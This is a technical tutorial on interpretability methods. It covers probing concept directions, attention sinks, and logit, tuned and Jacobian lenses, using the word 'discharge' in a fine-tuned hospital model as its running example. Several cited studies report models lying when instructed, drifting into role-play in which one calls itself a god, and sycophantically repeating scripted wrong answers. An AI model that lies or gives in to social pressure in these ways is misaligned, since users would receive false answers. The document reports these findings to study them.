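There is a structural reason for this switch. A hidden state can affect other positions only through the attention in later layers. After the last layer there is no attention left, so the final hidden state has a single use, to be multiplied by the unembedding matrix. With the loss L = −log p_c from the previous section, its gradient with respect to the normalised final hidden state h is

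∂L/∂h = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ − u_c

Training therefore favours weights that move h towards the unembedding row of the correct next token, u_c, and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. Nothing in this expression preserves the current word's meaning unless that meaning helps with the prediction.

This can be misleading when comparing models. If the hospital's notes often contain "discharge summary", fine-tuning may move the last hidden state at "discharge" towards "summary" without changing how the model distinguishes the word's senses. Busigin and Pinter avoided the last layer for a similar reason. Kaplan and colleagues offer the shift towards the next token as a possible explanation for the decline they saw after about layer 15.

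A direction can also rotate from one layer to the next. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel when each first became distinct, then perpendicular, and nearly opposite in later layers. The pattern held for a wide range of wordings of the instruction to lie.

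The instruction alone could thus change the sign of a projection onto the honest direction in a late layer. For the hospital model, this means fitting and applying a concept direction at the same layer, and giving both models the same prompt. If the fine-tuned model gets its usual chat instructions and the base model gets plain text, a difference between the two models may come from the instructions.

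### Why the first positions are unusual

The attention weights in each head sum to one, even when no token is relevant to that head. In many trained models, most of the weight then goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to. A position that receives weight in this way is called an attention sink. Its hidden state often has a few coordinates far larger than those of any ordinary token. The usual explanation is that these coordinates dominate the vector after normalisation, so later layers receive nearly the same input at that position whatever the token is. A head can then give the position a high weight while adding very little to the result.

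An unusually large hidden state at the start of a text can distort an average. If nine hidden states have a projection of 3 onto some direction and a tenth, at the start of the text, has a projection of 300, the average is 32.7. Cosine similarity is also unreliable at the start of a text, since the hidden states there may appear almost identical for two unrelated texts.

Skipping these positions is common. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions that the reference code for fitting one type of lens leaves out the first 16 positions of every prompt because they act as attention sinks. Some methods for detecting fine-tuning deliberately use the first few tokens, but to find traces of training rather than the meaning of a term. Sixteen is a convention, and very large vectors can also occur at punctuation marks or line breaks. Plotting the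 norm of the hidden state at each sampled position will usually reveal them.

### Sampling contexts for each sense

For "discharge", a reasonable sample might contain 200 sentences for each sense, taken from many documents, with the clue to the sense always before the word. The word should be the same token in every sentence, which rules out "Discharge" at the start of a sentence. If a sentence is too short to put the word beyond the first 16 positions, adding the same neutral introduction to every text fixes this.

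The two sets should also match in the number of tokens before the word. "Discharge" may come late in hospital letters, after a long history, but in the first line of a short instruction in electronics manuals. A probe could then separate the senses by position alone. Text after the word can be cut off. To separate sense from topic, some electrical examples should mention patients, and some hospital examples should mention equipment.

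Half of the sentences can then be used to scan the layers, and the other half to report the result at the chosen layer. Without this split, the reported score tends to be too high. Suppose the scan uses 50 sentences, balanced between the senses, and the hidden states contain no information about the sense. A probe would score 50% on average at any one layer, but the best of 32 independent scores would average about 65%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

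Sentences from the same document or built from the same template should all go into the same half. Otherwise the reported set may contain a near copy of a scanned sentence. Busigin and Pinter took a similar precaution: they kept all the splits of a word together when they divided their data, and they tested their probe in natural text only on words it had not seen in training.

The base and fine-tuned models may score highest at different layers, for instance 18 and 20. Comparing the models at those two layers would mix the effect of fine-tuning with the ordinary change between layers. A better approach is to choose one layer for both models using the scanning set and also report the scores at the surrounding layers.

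## Deriving a concept direction from labelled examples

At the chosen position and layer, each sentence in the sample provides one hidden state and one label, such as "hospital" or "electrical" for the sense of "discharge". A short calculation on the two groups of hidden states then gives a concept direction. It is harder to check that the direction tracks the sense of the word rather than something that accompanies it, such as the topic.

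### Three ways to calculate the direction

The simplest method averages each group and subtracts. If μ₊ is the mean hidden state in the hospital sentences and μ₋ the mean in the electrical ones, then

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

v = θ/‖θ‖

where v is the same direction with length 1. The score of a new hidden state h is h·v. The usual threshold is the score of the point halfway between the means, t = v·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, and a sentence that scores above t counts as a hospital sentence.

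Difference of means ignores the variation within each group. If formal sentences score higher than informal ones whatever the sense, a formal electrical sentence may land above the threshold. To correct for this, one subtracts from each hidden state the mean of its own group, computes the covariance matrix Σ of the remainders, and scores sentences with

w = Σ⁻¹θ

and the threshold w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. In a model of width 4,096, Σ has 4,096 rows and columns, but 500 sentences in two groups give it a rank of at most 498, so it has no inverse. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ solves the problem.

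A logistic probe learns its weights by optimisation. It predicts the probability of the hospital sense as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled sentences, where y is 1 for a hospital sentence and 0 for an electrical one. Most implementations add a penalty on the length of w. Without it, the weights would grow indefinitely whenever a plane separates the two groups perfectly.

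The choice between these methods depends on what the direction is for. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Llama 2 models. They point out that if another feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference, which improves classification but makes the weights a worse estimate of the truth direction. They also prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds the same direction as Σ⁻¹θ. The plain difference θ is therefore the more natural candidate for a concept direction, while Σ⁻¹θ or a logistic probe is better for classifying sentences like those in the sample. In their experiments, the methods classified statements about equally well in the larger models, but shifting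 hidden states along θ changed the model's true-or-false answers more than shifting them along the other directions did in seven of eight conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and their mean at "discharge" was (2.0, 0.5) in hospital sentences and (−1.0, 0.5) in electrical ones. The difference is θ = (3.0, 0), so the unit direction is v = (1, 0). The point halfway between the means is (0.5, 0.5), and its projection onto v gives a threshold of 0.5.

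A new sentence, "The engineer's report documented a complete discharge", has the hidden state (1.4, 2.0). Its score is 1.4, so the difference of means wrongly puts it on the hospital side.

Now suppose that the second coordinate rises with formality, and that within each group both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Then

Σ⁻¹θ = (8.33, −6.67)

which is a multiple of (1, −0.8). The corrected score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second, and the threshold becomes 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. The new sentence scores 1.4 − 0.8 × 2.0 = −0.2, which is on the electrical side. Its second coordinate is 1.5 above average, so formality probably accounts for 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 of its first coordinate.

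The corrected weights would be a misleading description of the concept. The two senses have the same average formality, yet the weight of −0.8 could suggest that the hospital sense is informal. The correction also relies on formality affecting new text the same way it affected the sample. Marks and Tegmark used it only on held-out statements from the dataset that supplied the training examples and used the plain difference on every other dataset.

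### Why hidden states might contain such directions

The linear representation hypothesis has an influential formal version by Park and colleagues. They define a concept through pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, and *Beyond the Black Box* describes how they state the hypothesis separately for a model's inputs and its outputs. To relate the two, they change the coordinates. In the form given by *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, the final hidden state h and a token's unembedding row u become

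h′ = R⁻ᵀh

u′ = R(u − u₀)

for an invertible matrix R and a constant vector u₀. The new dot product is h′·u′ = h·u − h·u₀. The term h·u₀ is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the predictions don't change. The angles between directions do change with R, however. Park and colleagues therefore propose a particular way of measuring them, the causal inner product, under which the direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it in the output correspond.

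A newer theory says what the projection might measure. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that a set of hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on generates both the text so far, x, and the next token. They prove that under certain conditions the final hidden state is approximately

h ≈ M[log p(z₁|x); log p(z₂|x); …] + b

where M is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and the brackets stack the log-probabilities of every value of every concept. For "discharge", one concept would be the word's sense. If it is possible to undo the mixing, some vector w gives

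w·h + constant ≈ log[p(hospital|x) / p(electrical|x)]

which has the same form as a logistic probe. The projection would then show how strongly the text implies the sense. A text that makes the hospital sense 90% likely would have a log-ratio of 2.2, and one that makes it 99% likely would have 4.6.

The theorem requires that the unembedding rows span the space, that the text leave almost no doubt about the concepts, and that different next tokens imply similar probabilities for the concepts. The second condition fails for "The discharge took hours", where "discharge" could have either sense. The theorem also covers only the final hidden state, so extending it to layer 20 is a guess.

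Liu and colleagues compared an unsupervised method based on the theorem with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For 27 concepts, they correlated each method's features with the outputs of linear classifiers trained on text pairs. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for their best variant and 0.60 to 0.70 for the sparse autoencoders. Because the reference was a linear classifier, this result supports the method more than the theorem.

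### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that not all representations are perfectly linear. The best-known exceptions come from Engels and colleagues, who found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, but a probe for Monday would still work because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a concept has only one dimension.

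Words with several senses raise a similar problem. If the sample included "discharge" in the sense of fluid from a wound, there would be three means. Three equidistant points do not fit on a line, so separating all three senses would take at least two directions.

A direction may also be less clear when the model has learned little about the subject. Yang and colleagues found that hidden states for true and false statements separated less clearly when the model consistently got the statements wrong. In later layers, these states formed curves in two-dimensional plots, and a single direction no longer described the difference well. The same could happen with a technical term that the base model has barely learned.

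Even a clear direction may work only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to lie nearly reverses the truth direction in later layers. Similarly, the left–right direction rotated when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. The classes remained linearly separable in both conditions, so a newly fitted probe would still separate them where the original direction failed.

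In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals as a text grew longer. They fitted a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. After a few turns, wrong answers to new questions scored higher than right ones. To make the direction more robust, they added opposite-day examples to the data used to fit it. They then replayed a role-play in which the model praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores reversed again on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

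A direction for "discharge" fitted on short, separate sentences may therefore fail in a long patient history or a chat. Testing it on unrelated sentences in the same chat might not reveal the problem, since Lampinen and colleagues' science questions barely moved, so the test sentences need to be about the same subject as the surrounding text.

### How the methods compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of methods. It used 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing the concept. The test set had about 72 texts per concept, including difficult negatives that use a word related to the concept in another sense.

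They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on a threshold. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) later ran the same test at one layer with a clustering method. This method groups hidden states around observed examples without using labels, then uses the labels to choose the best group for each concept.

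| Method | Average over two models and four layers | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Clustering, group chosen with labels | – | 0.937 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.921 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.755 |

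Wu and colleagues found that neither difference of means nor the logistic probe significantly outperformed the other. The sparse autoencoder did much better when they used the labels to select its feature than when they relied on the published description, and they attribute part of its poor result to those descriptions. Rumbelow's 0.937 may be slightly too high because it is the best of ten configurations, the lowest of which scored 0.832.

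A classifier that used only word counts, with no access to hidden states, came within 0.03 of the best methods on average. At layer 20 of the smaller model, it beat the sparse autoencoder even when the autoencoder's feature was chosen using labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifier exploits statistical patterns in text written by language models. The benchmark also tests whether a concept occurs anywhere in a passage, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the same method can identify the sense of a domain term such as "discharge" from the hidden state at that word.

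Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested on 113 classification datasets whether adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features improved on ordinary probes alone. They chose the method for each dataset using validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. There was no average gain with as few as two training examples or with unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison on training data with wrong labels, sparse autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression.

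The probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved its AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024.

These comparisons all start with a named concept and labels for it. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts not specified in advance. The two senses of "discharge" are already known, so labelled sentences and a difference of means are the better starting point. The ranking can also change when the aim is to influence the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better steering with sparse autoencoders after using labelled data to select the features.

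### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can classify its training sentences perfectly without having found anything. With 500 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, fitting every label exactly means solving 500 equations,

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

in 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that none of them lies in the flat subspace through the others, a solution exists for any set of labels, including labels from coin flips. Perfect training accuracy is then guaranteed and carries no information.

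Difference of means has the same weakness, because every training sentence pulls its group's mean towards itself. If the hidden states were pure noise, equally variable in all 4,096 coordinates, about 99.8% of the training sentences would still fall on the correct side of the threshold with 250 sentences per group. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

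Testing the probe on sentences not used to fit it reveals overfitting, since a probe trained on random labels scores about 50% on new sentences. The test set also needs to be large enough. With 200 test sentences and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a difference of that size between two probes could easily be due to chance.

Held-out sentences from the same source can still share a misleading pattern with the training set. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. In the larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Adding opposite statements to the training data also helped. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both contain the same two closely associated names, so a probe trained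 on both can't judge truth by that association. Similarly, training on electrical sentences that mention patients keeps a probe for "discharge" from relying on mentions of patients.

Testing the direction on held-out terms shows what it has captured. In a clinical letter, "sent home" should also score high on a direction for release from hospital. "Resistance" is a useful contrast because it can refer to bacteria or to a circuit. If the direction separates those two senses as well as it separates the labelled examples, it probably captures the difference between medical and electrical text and has little to do with leaving hospital.

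Hewitt and Liang propose another check, which is to train a second probe on random labels. Each word keeps the same label wherever it occurs, so this probe can succeed on new sentences only by recognising the words. The real probe's accuracy minus the second probe's, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the real probe's success goes beyond memorising words.

The random-label test needs adapting for a single domain term, since every example has the same word at the position under study. The random labels can be assigned to the clue words instead, so every sentence with "ward" might be labelled 1 and every sentence with "nurse" 0. If the real probe scores 95% on new sentences and the random-label probe scores 88%, the hidden state clearly encodes which clue word is present, and the real probe may be relying on that.

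A classifier trained on word counts from the text before "discharge" is another baseline. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model has disambiguated the word, because attention may have just copied topic words to that position. The most informative test sentences are those that this classifier misclassifies. Running the probe on the token embedding is also a useful check. In a model that doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings, the token embedding is the same in every sentence, so a score above chance suggests an error such as reading the wrong position.

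### Moving the direction to the fine-tuned model

If the direction passes these checks in the base model, the next step is to run the same held-out sentences through the fine-tuned model with the same prompt, and score their hidden states at the same layer using the base model's direction and threshold. Fitting a second direction to the fine-tuned model's hidden states on the training sentences shows whether the base model's direction misses anything about the concept.

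The threshold and the direction can fail separately. In the worked example, the mean scores are 2.0 and −1.0 and the threshold is 0.5. If scores within each sense follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the base model's accuracy is 93%. If fine-tuning then raises every score by 1.5, the same increase as in the earlier table for "discharge", the means become 3.5 and 0.5. Almost all hospital sentences still score above 0.5, but so do half of the electrical ones, and accuracy falls to 75%. The AUROC is 0.98 in both models because the ranking of the sentences hasn't changed. Moving the threshold to 2.0 restores the original accuracy.

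The main patterns have different explanations.

| Base direction on the fine-tuned model | Refitted direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, old threshold works | No better | No sign that the distinction changed |
| Good ranking, old threshold fails | No better | Both senses shifted along the direction |
| Poor ranking | Good ranking | The distinction remains but lies along another direction |
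| Poor ranking | Poor ranking | No linear distinction found at this layer and position |
| Poor ranking, as in the base model | Good ranking | Fine-tuning may have made the distinction readable |

The strength of the distinction can change even when the rankings are good in both models. If fine-tuning widened the gap between the means from 3 to 4 standard deviations, the AUROC would rise only from 0.983 to 0.998. When both directions rank poorly, the distinction may have moved to a neighbouring layer or may need more than one dimension, so the result doesn't show that the model has lost it.

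If only the refitted direction works, the old direction may have relied on a feature that merely accompanied the sense, such as medical topic, and fine-tuning may have changed that feature. Repeating the tests with crossed sentences and held-out terms in the fine-tuned model can help rule this out. If the refitted direction also separates the senses in the base model, fine-tuning didn't create the distinction along that direction.

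A low cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned directions can result from sampling error alone, since each direction is estimated from a limited sample. Suppose the true difference between the means has a length of 3, the variances within each sense add up to 400 over all coordinates, and there are 100 sentences per sense. The sampling error in θ then has an expected squared length of 400 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 8. Two directions estimated from separate samples with the same model would have a cosine similarity of about 9/(9 + 8) = 0.53. A fair comparison estimates the base model's direction on two separate halves of the sentences to find this baseline, then compares the base direction from one half with the fine-tuned direction from the other. Using the same sentences for both models would give the two directions the same sampling errors and make them look more alike.

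Some evidence suggests that directions can survive fine-tuning. No sparse autoencoders were available for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, so Wu and colleagues used ones trained on the base model. Features chosen with labels still reached an AUROC of 0.924 at layer 10 and 0.911 at layer 20. Because they chose these features using the instruction-tuned model's hidden states, the result shows that the dictionary still contained useful directions, but not that each one kept its meaning.

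Rumbelow compared base and instruction-tuned models and found that fine-tuning can greatly sharpen a distinction. The clustering method grouped the final hidden states of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. In the base Gemma-2-2B, between 2% and 23% of the harmful prompts, depending on the layer, fell into groups with no harmless ones. After instruction tuning, the figure was 99% at the best layer. Shuffling the labels reduced the base model's figures to almost zero, so the base model already distinguished some harmful prompts. Rumbelow attributes this to the prompts' topics. A probe that worked only after fine-tuning could likewise be detecting a distinction that the base model already partly made.

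## Translating a hidden state into vocabulary words

A lens is a fixed map that turns a hidden state from the middle of the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "discharge" after layer 20, the highest-scoring words might include "home", "voltage" or a word that nobody would have thought to test. A lens doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance, whereas a probe can only find one that someone has already named and labelled.

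The three main lenses all end with the model's own final steps, normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding matrix W_U. They differ in what they do to the hidden state before those steps.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, leaves the hidden state h as it is:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Translating a hidden state into vocabulary words shows which token the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing, according to *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, where only a few updates remain. It gets worse in earlier layers, which may store the same information along different directions.

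Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The unembedding row for "hospital" is (1, 0), and the row for "voltage" is (0, 1). At layer 10 the model stores the hospital sense in the second coordinate, and later layers swap the two coordinates. Leaving normalisation aside, a hidden state of (0.5, 2) at layer 10 becomes (2, 0.5) at the end, so "hospital" scores higher than "voltage". The logit lens applies the unembedding to the layer 10 state, before the swap, so it gives "hospital" a score of 0.5 and "voltage" a score of 2.

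Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise evidence from Belrose and colleagues that this happens in real models. The further apart two layers are, the more the covariance of their hidden states differs. Logit lens readouts are also biased towards certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct for this. It learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

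tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the divergence D(P‖Q) between the model's final next-token distribution, P, and the lens's distribution, Q, on ordinary text. In the example above, the trained A would swap the coordinates.

The tuned lens has a weakness because it is trained only to predict the model's final output. Given the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model probably has to identify Mars first and then retrieve "red". A hidden state in the middle of the model may encode Mars, and someone using a lens would like to see "Mars" in the list. But if anything in that state correlates with "red", the lens can use it to predict "red", even if later layers never use that part of the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip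 ahead to the output on prompts like this, and that it was less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

For the hospital model, a tuned lens at "discharge" might therefore return "summary" simply because "discharge summary" is a common phrase in its notes.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Its matrix comes from measuring how changes to a hidden state affect the model's final hidden states. Adding a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final hidden state at position t′ by approximately Kδ, where K is the Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j of K is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. In the two-coordinate example, K has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so it swaps the two coordinates.

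K depends on the text and on both positions. The J-lens therefore uses an average:

J₍ℓ₎ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h₍ℓ₎(t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J₍ℓ₎h))

If J₍ℓ₎ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Averaging is meant to keep a hidden state's general tendency to make the model output a word, and to cancel out effects specific to one text. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank high even if the model would only output it several tokens later.

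Computing the matrix takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, or 4,096 backward passes for a model as wide as the hospital's. After that, reading a hidden state takes one matrix multiplication.

The J-lens also assigns a direction to every token. If u is a token's unembedding row, the token's score before normalisation is h·v, where v = J₍ℓ₎ᵀu. This v is a candidate concept direction, and computing it requires no labelled sentences. For example, the vector for "home" could be compared with the difference of means for release from hospital. The two may not agree, because the J-lens vector comes from effects on the output and the difference of means comes from differences between sentences.

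### Tests of the Jacobian lens

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The J-lens ranked "Soccer" high just before the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the hidden state's components along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving the rest of the state unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

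The researchers built the J-lens vectors from effects on the output, so some success was to be expected. A more informative test used concept vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

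The lens can also show content that is absent from the text. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

Evidence from open models is more mixed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. They had scripted participants in a discussion all give the same wrong answer, then selected the cases in which the model gave in and repeated it. For these cases, they measured how often each lens ranked the original intermediate entity (here Spain) among its top 100 tokens at the start of the model's answer, and subtracted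 the rate for an unrelated entity.

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figure for the J-lens was 0.03. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou had selected layers where the J-lens did better than the logit lens on a separate set of questions, which favours the J-lens. The results also depend on the cutoff at 100. When they compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens also placed the original entity above the unrelated one, by a margin similar to the J-lens's in Qwen3.6-27B and a little larger in Gemma. A word missing from the top of a logit lens list may still rank unusually high, so recording the full rank of each word of interest is better.

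Results for small models also differ. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports results from a model with 0.8 billion weights. For a French sentence about the season after summer, "season" and "summer" appear near the top of the J-lens list, while the logit lens ranks them around 1,000th or lower. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. It makes sense to test both lenses on questions with a known intermediate step before relying on either in a new model.

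### When the average Jacobian is a good summary

A model's later layers are not linear, so it isn't obvious why one averaged matrix should approximate them. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare this matrix with the best linear readout, the one that predicts the final hidden states from h with the smallest average squared error.

The argument is easiest to follow for a hidden state with one coordinate. Let f(h) be the average final state that follows h. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h), and the J-lens uses the average of the derivative f′(h). If h is normally distributed with mean μ, variance σ² and density p, then p′(h) = −(h − μ)p(h)/σ². Integration by parts gives

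average of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh = Cov(f(h), h)/σ²

so the two slopes are equal. With many coordinates, the same argument gives J = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting line when h is normally distributed, but the two can differ for other distributions. Take f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If h is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the best slope is 1, because the line has to pass through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Even in the normal case, no straight line can reproduce the curve.

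Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish between error caused by non-linearity and error caused by hidden states that aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, which is consistent with the poor readouts from early layers.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the assumption of normality. Some coordinates of transformer hidden states are far larger than the rest, as at the attention sinks described earlier. They also point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. Their alternative account asks which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write

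‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final states, ρ₁ measures how constant the effect is across later positions, and ρ₂ how consistent it is across texts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. If adding v raises the score of "home" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the average effect is zero. A weaker direction that raises it by 0.5 in both texts survives.

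Their tests used an idealised statistical model and a toy transformer, but the identity follows from the definition of J. It suggests that the lens favours stable content, such as a document's topic, over content whose effect changes with the context. It also implies that a direction can account for much of the variance in the hidden states and still barely show up in the lens's output. This could happen with the sense of "discharge" if its effect on the output varies from note to note. A probe might then separate the senses where the J-lens shows no difference.

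### Clearer early layers and the J++ lens

Noisy readouts in early layers could mean that these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there. *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post, gives evidence that the lens fails. Fitting a J-lens involves passing gradients back through every later layer, and errors build up on the way. The R-lens changes the backward pass without changing the model's output. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, simplifies the gradient of the MLP's non-linear function, and splits the gradient evenly between the gate and up branches.

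One prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it from layer 14. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate answer from the hidden states reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens direction did, which makes it less likely that the clearer lists are an artefact. The readouts did not improve in the smallest models, however.

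Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combine this kind of backward pass with a second change in the J++ lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters by similarity and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. The final matrix is a weighted sum:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

Choosing the weights requires questions labelled with their unspoken intermediate steps. For example, the label for "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" is "heart". The method uses only questions the model answers correctly, and adjusts the weights so that the lens displays the intermediate step. A cluster whose Jacobian gives incoherent words gets a small or negative weight.

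A model with 32 layers has only 256 such weights, which limits how closely they can fit the questions. They are still tuned to single words that serve as a step towards an answer. A lens that displays "heart" well in a quiz question hasn't been shown to display the sense of a word in a clinical note well. Yan and colleagues improved the J-lens without any labels by keeping only the 10–20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians. The average number of places in a prompt where a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten rose from 18.7 to about 22. Keeping only the top 1% reduced it to 16.5. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

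### Diagnoses of more than one token

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the restriction to single tokens as a limitation of all three lenses. "Heart failure" has no row in the unembedding matrix, so it can't appear in the list. "Heart" and "failure" may both rank high, but they would also rank high in a note that mentions a heart attack and kidney failure. The problem is worse for "pneumothorax" if its first token is "p", since a high rank for "p" is almost no evidence for that particular word.

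When a name had several words, Ni and Zou looked up the first token of each content word, ignored words such as "University", and used the best rank. They also discarded any token shared by two of the names they were comparing. For diagnoses, this rule would remove "failure" when comparing heart failure with kidney failure, leaving "heart" and "kidney". But taking the best of several ranks gives longer names an advantage, so the control names should have the same number of tokens.

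A less direct option is to look for single-token words associated with the diagnosis, such as "lung" and "collapsed" for a pneumothorax. These words can support an interpretation but can't distinguish the diagnosis from a similar condition. Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions of the J-lens to words and phrases of several tokens. Another approach is to insert the hidden state into a model that generates text, which can use as many tokens as the phrase needs.

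### What a top-ranked word means

Suppose the J-lens ranks "home" first for the hidden state at "discharge" in "The patient is ready for discharge". This means that, on average over many texts, a hidden state like this one makes the model more likely to write "home", either next or later. The ranking doesn't show that the hidden state means "home", or that the model has interpreted "discharge" as leaving hospital.

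Softmax ranks every word in the vocabulary for any vector, including random noise, so some word always ranks first. The ranking becomes informative when compared with the rankings at the same layer for other sentences or for random vectors of the same length.

A word can also be missing from the list even when the model uses the information it describes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens readouts. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical property both times, but its name appeared only when the task called for it. A fine-tuned model could likewise handle the hospital sense of "discharge" correctly without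 any hospital word near the top of the list.

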